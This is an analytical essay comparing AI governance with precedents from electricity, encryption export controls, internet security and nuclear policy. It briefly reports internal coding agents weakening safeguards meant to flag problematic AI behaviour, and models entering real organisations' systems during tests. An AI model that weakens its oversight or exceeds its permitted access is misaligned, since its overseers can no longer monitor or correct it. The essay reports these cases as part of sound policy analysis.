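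Scientists in other fields use AI less ambitiously. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the output. They had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan, so other scientists probably use AI less. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI.

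AI research agents can spread most easily inside AI companies, where staff understand the tools, most of the work is already on a computer, and no regulator has to approve a new way of running an experiment. General Electric was in a similar position in the 1890s. It electrified its Schenectady plant early because it made the motors, but most other manufacturers took decades to follow. OpenAI's experience is therefore weak evidence about how soon a hospital or a building firm will reorganise around AI.

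### What electricity could not do

The strongest objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI can help with its own development and adoption, which electric motors could not do. An AI developer can use its current model to help build the next one. A company can use a model to map its procedures, suggest a simpler arrangement and write the software for it, whereas factory owners had to find out by trial and error where to put their lathes.

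*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published in 2026, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI will spread slowly, and even that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about the technology. Earlier technologies helped people to think or act, whereas AI can increasingly do the thinking itself. If a comparison is needed, the critique suggests smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years. It also notes that the 2024 survey counted individual users and left out AI that companies build into their own systems.

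The critique cites chess as a warning. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted chess between teams of one person and one computer, and for years he maintained that such teams could beat the best computers. By about 2013 the human partner no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor know this history but think chess is unusual because it rewards speed. They say that people in many other fields already perform about as well as the randomness of the world allows. That seems plausible for predicting elections, but much less so for mathematics or drug design, where people show no obvious sign of being near the limit.

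Narayanan and Kapoor already answered the argument about self-improvement in their essay. They argue that AI's effects would be gradual even if progress in methods could be sped up without limit, because both the benefits and the risks come mainly from using AI, not developing it. A company that invented a better model every week would still have to test the models' medical uses on patients. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so each has to discover for itself how best to use AI.

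This reply is convincing for hospitals but less so for offices. Old factories full of shafts were the main cause of delay in electrification, and most offices have no equivalent. Price is also much less of an obstacle. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about five- to tenfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. Even at its fastest rate of decline, the price of electricity would have needed about 15 years to fall fivefold. People still need to experiment with new ways of working, but AI can shorten the experiments. Old software, professional licences and uncertainty about who is liable for mistakes will probably be the hardest obstacles to remove.

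The reply is weakest on risk, because a criminal who wants to break into a company's computers does not need to reorganise an institution or wait for a regulator. Some risks also arise before a model reaches any customer. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Narayanan and Kapoor could count this as a use of AI, but it began without any of the delays they describe. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect that the economy will have time to adjust, but not that people responsible for safety will.

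### How electricity became safer

The early history of electrical safety seems encouraging for people who want ordinary rules for AI. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted in the wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a lunchtime crowd. City workers began cutting down dangerous wires, and many streets went back to gas lamps for part of the winter. For years New York had wanted companies to bury their wires, but the companies had fought this in court until public anger made that much harder.

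Accidents led people to demand rules, but did not ensure that they would demand the right ones. Businesses tried to use the accidents against their competitors. Edison, who sold direct current, called for a ban on his rivals' alternating current and claimed that burying their wires would only move the deaths indoors. Gas companies also encouraged people to fear electricity, although gas lighting caused more fires.

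Fire insurers often acted on electrical safety before governments did. New York's fire underwriters issued wiring rules in 1881, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules. In 1894 insurers backed a small laboratory in Chicago, later called Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical equipment. It published a list of approved products in 1898. Engineers, insurers and manufacturers agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897. The code had no legal force at first, but cities and states gradually wrote it into their laws.

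Prices and service needed a different kind of rule because electricity supply tended towards monopoly. A second company that strung wires along a street already served by another added a great deal of cost and little benefit. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran a large electricity company in Chicago, asked for state regulation, partly because he feared that cities would take over companies like his. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate electricity companies, and most other states soon followed. A company usually got a district to itself, and in return it had to serve everyone there at prices the commission approved.

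Britain relied more on public ownership. Hundreds of small suppliers had left it with costly electricity and incompatible systems, so in 1926 Parliament created the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid. The board was publicly owned but was run much like a business, and it bought power from the most efficient stations. The government nationalised the rest of the industry in 1948 and began selling most of it in 1990. The grid is a good example of state intervention helping a general-purpose technology spread, because no private supplier had enough reason to build it alone.

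Each of these measures worked because of something about electricity that AI may lack.

| Measure | Enabling condition | How well AI meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules after accidents | Harm was local, and people could usually see what had caused it | Partly: some failures are obvious, but others are hard to trace to a model |
| Product testing | A socket on the wall was the same as the one in the laboratory | Poorly: developers update models, and users can modify open-weight ones |
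| Lower premiums for safer buildings | Fires were frequent, and an insurer could afford to pay for most of them | Well for routine errors, badly for a catastrophe |
| Control of prices and service | One company owned the only wires in a district | Poorly: customers can choose between several developers |

The first condition matters most for the gravest risks. Electricity killed people one or a few at a time, so cities could learn from each death before the next. When a rule came two years late, people died in the meantime, but the rule could still protect others. Writing rules after accidents could also work for many of AI's smaller harms, such as those from a faulty tool for screening medical scans, but it cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody able to write the rules.

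Insurance has a related weakness. An insurer that covered thousands of buildings could count on most of them not burning down in the same year, and it could use records of past fires to decide what to charge. Thousands of companies may now rely on the same AI model, so a single flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones. Insurers could still encourage good practice in ordinary business uses of AI, as they did with wiring.

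The monopoly condition could become easier to meet if training costs leave only one or two developers at the frontier. A government could then offer a developer some protection from competition in return for safety obligations, as state commissions did with electricity companies. It cannot offer this protection while several companies are close together and open-weight models are a few months behind.

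### Electricity in war

Electricity affected war very differently from the atomic bomb, which seemed to settle the outcome in 1945. People who fear an AI arms race often imagine a single decisive invention like the bomb. *Engines of power* (2023), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Allan Dafoe, then at DeepMind, traces how armed forces adopted electricity in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and calls the process a "general-purpose military transformation".

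They identify three features of such a transformation. Its effects are broad, because armed forces used electricity for communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons. The effects are slow, because electrical equipment took decades to spread from one branch to another. The effects are partly indirect, because electrified factories could produce more of everything an army needed, including weapons that used no electricity. These features make it very difficult to foresee how a general-purpose technology will change warfare, or to judge its importance by looking only at weapons.

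Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies can widen the gap between strong and weak armed forces. A country can buy a dynamo, but it needs engineers, factories and power stations to make electricity useful throughout its armed forces. Some scholars had expected the gap to narrow, because private companies develop these technologies and sell them widely. Ding and Dafoe cite as an example an article by Michael Horowitz, who also criticises the nuclear comparison.

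Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, during the war with Japan, but the country's electrical industry was too weak to repeat this success across the armed forces. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, so its difficulty with electricity was not simply a failure to adopt new military technology. A navy could acquire submarines without electrifying the country's economy.

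The comparison is a clever way to separate the effect of a general-purpose technology from a country's other weaknesses, but it rests on very few cases. Navies and armies also have different needs, and Russia had strong reasons to want submarines. Still, the comparison fits the wider history of industrialisation, in which some countries gained much more from steam engines than others with the same access to them. It suggests that a rival who stole the weights of a leading model would gain less military power than one who stole a finished weapon, unless it also had the chips, engineers and businesses to use the model widely. It also suggests that an agreement limited to a few AI weapons would leave most of AI's military value unrestricted.

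Electricity did eventually contribute to a decisive weapon. The Manhattan Project put its uranium enrichment plants in Tennessee partly because the region's public power system could supply enormous amounts of electricity. Without cheap, abundant power, the United States could not have enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by 1945, 63 years after Edison began selling electricity. A general-purpose technology can therefore spread slowly through armed forces for decades and still help someone build a weapon that suddenly changes the balance of power. If AI greatly speeds up weapons research, this could happen much sooner than it did with electricity, because AI can supply ideas for the weapon as well as the means of making it.

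## Computing, the internet and encryption as precedents

Electricity spread slowly partly because every factory needed its own motors and wiring. Software can spread faster because another copy of a program costs almost nothing, and a company can deliver it to millions of customers in a day. AI models spread in much the same way. Private companies developed most modern software, sold the same products to banks and armies, and competed with programmers who gave their work away. AI has a similar mix of closed products and free downloads.

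A large AI model needs a lot of computing power for every answer, so most people use it on machines that the developer controls or rents. A company that sold a word processor in 1995 did not know what its customers typed, whereas an AI developer can look for dangerous requests and refuse them. Computing is therefore the closest precedent for open-weight models, which people can run wherever they like.

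### The dispute over encryption

In the 1990s the American government tried to keep encryption software from spreading. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Governments and armies were almost its only users until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public-key cryptography. The method let two people communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a key, which made encryption practical for businesses and private citizens. It also threatened the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

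According to Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the US government first tried to treat encryption research like information about nuclear bomb design, which was legally secret from the moment of discovery. The NSA hoped that a committee of academics would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee suggested only that researchers might voluntarily show the agency their papers.

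Officials resorted to export controls. American law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence for each foreign sale and had to name the customer. The rules also weakened the encryption Americans used, because the typical computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of each product.

The dispute was largely about key length. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. In 1992 the government agreed to approve products quickly if their keys had no more than 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of that year could break such a key in about a month, and the other times in the table follow from that estimate.

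| Key length | Year the rules made export fairly easy | Time for a 1992 personal computer to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1992 | About a month |
| 56 bits | 1998 | About 5,500 years |
| 128 bits | 2000 | About 26 trillion trillion years |

Specialised machines found encryption keys much faster. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. Two months later the US government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without a licence. By then customers wanted 128 bits, which cost them almost nothing extra.

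Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, had ignored these limits in 1991 when he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached users abroad. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that the Justice Department investigated him for three years over possible export violations, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did nothing. When the engineer Phil Karn asked about a different book of encryption code, officials told him he could send the book abroad but not a disk containing the same code.

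In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. Telephones with the chip would have strong encryption, but two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key and release the halves to police who had legal authority for a wiretap. Use was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many of the telephones that other customers would follow. Two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable.

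Then Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a way around the wiretap. Each call carried a block of data that led officials to the right key, and the receiving chip checked that the block was valid with a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then hold a conversation that the government could not unscramble. Clipper never recovered, and later proposals to have private companies hold the keys also failed.

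The export rules also faced legal challenges. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeals judges ruled that the licence requirement violated his freedom of speech. They reasoned that programmers read source code to learn and exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over who could publish. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a second appeals court held that the constitution protects source code as speech. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

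The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and programmers who published their source code only had to notify an official. Some restrictions remained on sales to foreign governments and on equipment for protecting communications networks, the main targets of American interception.

Accounts differ on why the government gave way. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the computer industry's warnings about lost growth defeated the plans for government access to encryption keys. Diffie and Landau attribute the change in the export rules mainly to the internet and open-source software. They were not neutral, since both worked for a computer company, Sun Microsystems, and Diffie had testified against Clipper. Congress was also moving against the controls, and a majority of the House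 of Representatives, 258 members, sponsored a bill to relax them.

### What the controls had depended on

According to Diffie and Landau, export controls held back encryption for forty of the fifty years that the United States relied on them. In the 1950s, a few companies made encryption machines, mostly for governments, and an official could stop a shipment. Encryption was excludable then, but by the 1990s it no longer was, because anyone could copy a program. The controls also assumed an identifiable manufacturer, which made no sense for software written by volunteers in several countries.

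Foreign companies filled whatever gap the rules left. A study that Kehl and colleagues cite counted more than 500 of them making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries by June 1999. It found that their products were, on average, about as good as American ones. Schneier (1999) recalls in *International Cryptography* that the administration at first denied that foreign products existed, then argued that they were no good after several studies found hundreds.

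An open-weight model is much like PGP after 1991, because nobody can recall the copies. An unreleased frontier model is closer to an encryption machine of the 1950s. One company has it, officials know where that company is, and a rival would have to steal a copy. The encryption dispute is therefore good evidence that governments cannot control published weights, but much weaker evidence that they cannot regulate training or release.

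We can also learn little from the dispute about how dangerous releasing an AI model would be. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and officials worried about losing access to messages they wanted to read. Criminals did eventually use strong encryption in ransomware, which locks a victim's files, but they still need some other way into the victim's computer. A model that finds security flaws can provide one. Encryption made online banking and shopping much safer once the controls were gone, but the government's mistake about encryption is not enough reason to expect such a good result from releasing every AI model.

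The Bernstein ruling may not protect model weights. The judges relied on the fact that people write source code partly for others to read. That is true of the code that trains a model, but the weights can be several hundred billion numbers, and nobody can learn an idea by reading them.

Deliberately weak encryption left a security weakness that lasted much longer than the policy behind it. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites use the short keys that American companies had once built for export, and then break those keys within hours. Programmers had left the old option in place for more than a decade after it stopped serving any purpose.

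### Security without restricting computers

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing weak passwords. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they could run nothing else. The program, known as the Morris worm, reached an estimated 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet.

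Within weeks of the Morris worm in 1988, the Pentagon's research agency funded the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff collected reports of attacks and told administrators what to fix. A court convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, under an existing computer crime law, and Congress did not restrict who could own a computer or write a program for one.

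The rest of the system developed piecemeal. People who discovered a flaw could tell only the software's maker, which often did nothing, or publish it, which also alerted criminals. Many settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a deadline. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's security researchers have generally allowed 90 days since 2014. Makers began releasing fixes, called patches, on a regular schedule and later installing them automatically. In 1995 the browser company Netscape began paying outsiders who reported flaws, an arrangement now known as a bug bounty.

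Researchers also automated the search for software flaws. In the late 1980s Barton Miller, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, had his students feed random characters into standard Unix programs, and a quarter to a third of them crashed. This technique, called fuzzing, became a normal part of software testing. By 2023, a free fuzzing service that Google started in 2016 for open-source projects had helped find more than 10,000 security flaws.

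All of this took a long time, and the delay harmed users. In February 2000 a 15-year-old Canadian knocked the websites of Yahoo, Amazon and eBay offline. Bill Gates did not tell Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features until January 2002. Software licences usually disclaimed liability for damage, so a company could profit by releasing a product early while its customers bore the losses from break-ins. Patches also protect only those who install them. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used.

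The liability problem remains. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the British government's latest budget included plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said everyone had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades.

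### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan think the internet's history shows how to deal with criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. They argued this in May 2026 in reply to Derek Thompson, the journalist who had interviewed Jack Clark of Anthropic.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) praises Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay on AI as a normal technology and finds that it fits the economic evidence. He accepts that new technologies, like coal mining, usually go through a dangerous early period before rules catch up. But in setting out the opposing view, he observes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". As Kapoor and Narayanan describe his argument, AI is unusual because models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect. He concludes that AI is abnormal, and that an abnormal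 technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Unforeseen abilities are a serious problem for anyone who relies on resilience. A city can prepare for floods because it knows what water does, but if a new model has an ability that nobody looked for, defenders will start preparing only after attackers have it. Holding the model back gives testers time to find the ability first. But restrictions also depend on somebody noticing the danger, and a regulator who tests only for hacking and biology will approve a model whose surprising ability lies elsewhere. Unknown risks are therefore a better reason to release models slowly, to a few users at first, than to forbid a list of abilities.

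The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a reply by Kapoor and Narayanan that defines what makes an intervention extraordinary. Such an intervention tends to address harm that officials expect rather than harm that has occurred. It restricts parties who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose model a criminal misuses. It also bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

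By this standard they consider chip export controls modest, and they see some value in voluntary testing before release if it gives defenders time. They object to trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation indefinitely. Because rivals catch up within months, a government determined to succeed would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would also have to do the same for the next digital technology.

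They support this with examples of earlier overreach. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. They also cite encryption. But in both cases the government ended up with narrower powers than it had sought, so these examples only weakly support the prediction that restrictions on AI would keep growing. However, encryption had rich companies and a well-organised public campaign on its side, and AI restrictions might not meet the same resistance if they suited the largest developers.

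Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with fuzzing is more persuasive. For years, fuzzing tools that anyone could download have automatically searched software for flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, because a company can run them on its own source code and internal systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend the same advantage to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies by paying experts to use AI to search their systems for flaws.

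Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute acknowledges why the government has not built this resilience. Doing so requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, which the federal government does badly, whereas a president can act alone against a handful of AI companies. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, but the difficulty they describe is also a reason to doubt that resilience will arrive in time.

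### Where defence is slow

Internet security, like electrical safety, could rely on learning from failure, and a software fix cost almost nothing to copy. Biosecurity has neither advantage, because a single engineered epidemic could do more harm than all the computer worms in history, and each person has to be vaccinated individually.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even with AI's help, someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These proposals are sensible, but the first two are non-proliferation applied to biological materials instead of AI. Compulsory screening would also have some marks of an extraordinary intervention, because it would be precautionary and would burden DNA companies that have attacked nobody.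 It seems justified anyway, because it inconveniences honest customers only slightly and because physical materials are much easier to withhold than model weights.

Attacks on computers offer a more direct test. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026, companies were finding and fixing flaws at an extraordinary rate. Linux developers had patched more than a thousand in one month in the kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

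The attackers used software that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found that these AI agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now. They exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

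Speed alone can make old weaknesses much more dangerous, because a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose that half of the organisations that still have a flaw install the patch every 30 days. After t days, the share still exposed is

2^(−t/30).

If attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into a working attack, half of the organisations are still exposed when they finish. If AI cuts that time to one day, 98 per cent are still exposed. To bring the share back down to half, organisations would have to install patches 30 times as fast, which is hard for a hospital that cannot switch off its scanners whenever an update arrives.

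Attackers also need less skill than before. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for misusing its models in cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer separated the more dangerous users from the less dangerous ones. The two groups differed instead in how well they coordinated the AI's work.

Defenders are using AI too. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that officials who tried frontier models on their own departments' services made 407 findings, some of them critical. The government has also set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy. But the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, whereas a defender's agent could shut down the hospital it is supposed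 to protect. The NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems, but only if they invest in it. One of its senior technologists expects attackers to benefit more in the short term.

The autumn's attacks support Kapoor and Narayanan's view of what would help, since basic maintenance would have stopped most of them and holding back the newest models would have done little against criminals who used cheap open ones. But the attacks also give some reason to doubt that institutions will do that maintenance. Many organisations had not installed available patches, even though the NCSC had been recommending such maintenance for years.

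### Written programs and trained models

An ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote. It may surprise its author, as the Morris worm probably did, but a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and test the result. Developers train an AI model on examples and rewards instead of writing its rules, and its behaviour can include things they neither intended nor noticed. When they find a problem, there is no line to correct, but they can train the model further or put filters around it, and then test whether the problem has gone.

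Patching an AI model also differs from patching software. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can replace it for every customer at once, which software makers could not do in the 1990s, but it cannot change copies that people have downloaded. The owner of a vulnerable computer usually wants the patch, whereas a criminal using an open-weight model does not want an update that makes it refuse his requests.

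The larger difference is autonomy. The Morris worm could use only the few attack methods its author had given it, so administrators stopped it by closing those routes. An AI agent can work on a task for hours, notice that one method has failed and try something its user never suggested. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. Internet security is designed on the assumption that a malicious person is behind each attack, and the law can punish that person afterwards, but neither helps much when the people running a system meant no harm.

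Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Derek Thompson is about misuse, so it does not address whether people can control advanced AI whose goals differ from theirs. Their earlier essay claimed that people can. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that claim and five others. The history of software cannot settle the disagreement, because no earlier program pursued goals flexibly enough to test the claim.

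Computing is also a poor precedent because AI is easier to govern in one respect. In 1991 one programmer with an ordinary computer could write encryption that the NSA would struggle to break, and officials could not know who might do it next. Only a few companies can train a frontier AI model, so a government can list them and send an inspector to each. This advantage lasts only until someone publishes a similar model.

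## Which individual policies carry over to AI

A government that has listed the companies able to train frontier models still has to decide what to ask of them. Many proposals take their answer from nuclear history. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language research on governing AI that draws explicitly on a nuclear case, and found 43 works. Hatz sorted them into four problem areas: the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety rules within a single country.

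Hatz's main finding is that researchers often use the nuclear case in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. This defends the comparison against critics who say the two are too different. Researchers take concepts from the nuclear case, such as deterrence, and warnings from policies that failed. They also use it to make bold proposals respectable, since officials once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

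Her selection probably favours the comparison. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so the 43 would rarely include work by a researcher who had considered the comparison and dropped it.

The defence is convincing for concepts, because a term like "deterrence" can help people describe how two rivalries differ. It is weaker for warnings, which have to pass the same test as recommendations. A policy's failure is a warning for AI only if whatever made the policy fail is also true of AI.

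### International ownership

It is easy to draw the wrong lesson from the Baruch Plan. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They warn that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. The warning is sensible, but the Baruch Plan supports it only if a fairer plan might have succeeded.

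The first version, in March 1946, was fairer. Dean Acheson, David Lilienthal and a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating. They proposed that a United Nations authority own all uranium mining, refining and production, and run its own reactors. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

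Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, made it tougher by demanding swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto, and a survey of Soviet resources first. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their secrets about uranium and scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. The Soviet counterproposal favored Moscow, requiring the United States to destroy its bombs within three months.

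*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, which reinforced one another. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep their country's bombs because the US army had become too small to defend Europe, and they expected the American monopoly to last for years. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. So a fairer first step would probably have changed little.

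Some researchers want to revive the idea for AI. Hatz describes a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues that returns to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and mentions the possibility of an international monopoly over compute. The authority proposed in 1946 would have taken over a handful of government plants with little commercial value, whereas an AI authority would have to take over a large part of the world's most valuable industry, without the shock of a world war and two destroyed cities.

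One obstacle to agreement is smaller for AI than it was for nuclear weapons in 1946. Only the United States had the bomb then, so any sequence of steps favoured one side. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a balanced bargain would have been easier between equals, and the United States and China are much closer to equal in AI. This is a reason to hope for a limited exchange between the two, such as notifying each other of large training runs, but it does little to support international ownership.

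The history also gives only modest support to citing bold precedents to make bold proposals respectable. International control did become official American policy, but by the middle of 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating mainly for propaganda, so a government's radical proposal is weak evidence that it would accept the result.

### Secrecy

The leaks from the Manhattan Project are a better warning because they had a clearer cause. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Soviet spies obtained 10,000 typewritten pages, by one Soviet estimate, even though a research laboratory was hidden in the desert. John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary in London, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's main report on the bomb in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of its contents. The physicist Klaus Fuchs later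 supplied very detailed information from Los Alamos on the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years.

Secrecy could give information away. When the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals, Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, then cut a sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition. The Soviets compared the two editions line by line and learned that the problem mattered.

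Ord uses this history to argue against a plan to build more powerful AI systems first and work on controlling them just before they reach general intelligence. The plan depends on a lead over rivals long enough to do the safety work. He estimates that important ideas would leak within about two months to two years, even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, and that rivals would then be too close behind to leave much time. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside the work on making systems more powerful.

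Ord takes seriously the objection that only the Soviets spied so well, and that they had unusual advantages. They were American allies at the time, and recruits who sympathized with communism often refused payment. He still expects spying to work for those who choose to use it. His conclusion about AI doesn't depend much on spies, because staff who change employers carry ideas with them and each new product shows rivals what is possible. During the war, the knowledge that a bomb could work was one of the most valuable secrets, since governments hesitated to spend so much on something that might fail, but a company can't keep the equivalent secret about a model it sells.

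Some wartime secrecy worked. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb or their results on reactor design. An AI developer can also gain time by not publishing a training method, but it would be unwise to base a safety plan on that delay lasting years.

### The non-proliferation bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less than the Baruch Plan would have. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to admit inspectors. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology and were promised help from countries that had it. The nuclear-armed states also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Those states still have nuclear weapons, and other members regularly complain about this.

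According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They do not expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint.

The bargain also required suppliers to have something other countries wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. Altman's proposal for a US-led forum, which would give members access to AI if they follow its rules, relies on the same condition. Hatz describes another version, "NPT+" by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and a share of the benefits.

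An AI supplier can keep more control over its product than a nuclear supplier can. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Canada could not take the reactor back. A company that provides a model through its own data centres can see how a customer uses it and end the service at once, although the customer may already have trained another model on the first model's answers.

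Access to AI models is worth much less as a reward for accepting the rules when a country that rejects them can download an open-weight model a few months behind the best. Chips are a better reward because they are much harder to obtain elsewhere. A bargain that offers chips to members, as "Chips for Peace" proposes, is therefore more likely to work than one that offers only access to models.

IAEA inspections rely on a material that inspectors can measure and on a bargain in which most governments admitted inspectors partly because they wanted reactors and fuel. The United States and China already have frontier models, so an AI inspectorate has nothing similar to offer them. Each would have to want inspections because it feared what the other might build.

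### Deterrence and sabotage

During the Cold War, each superpower knew that if it attacked first, the other would still have enough weapons to destroy it. This situation, called mutual assured destruction, depended on weapons that could survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their defences against missiles so that both would remain vulnerable.

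Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) adapted the idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence. They could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage states from trying. Here too, governments would keep themselves vulnerable, by not giving their AI projects the heaviest protection and by putting data centres far from cities.

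*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered critics of MAIM six months later. It accepts that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation while MAIM relies on acting first, and argues that critics should therefore stop judging MAIM by nuclear standards, such as whether the victim can identify the attacker. This is fair, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is little evidence that MAIM would work.

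A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that superintelligence is worth V to a state, that the project costs C, and that sabotage stops it with probability s. If the rival also inflicts a further loss L whenever it stops the project, the state is better off giving up only when

s > (V − C) / (V + L).

Suppose the prize is worth a hundred times what the project costs. If sabotage would destroy only the project, L (the state's additional loss) is zero, and the state should go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. If the state would also suffer a loss ten times as large as the prize, a 9 per cent chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. Nuclear retaliation threatens this kind of additional loss, which is why even doubtful threats were frightening.

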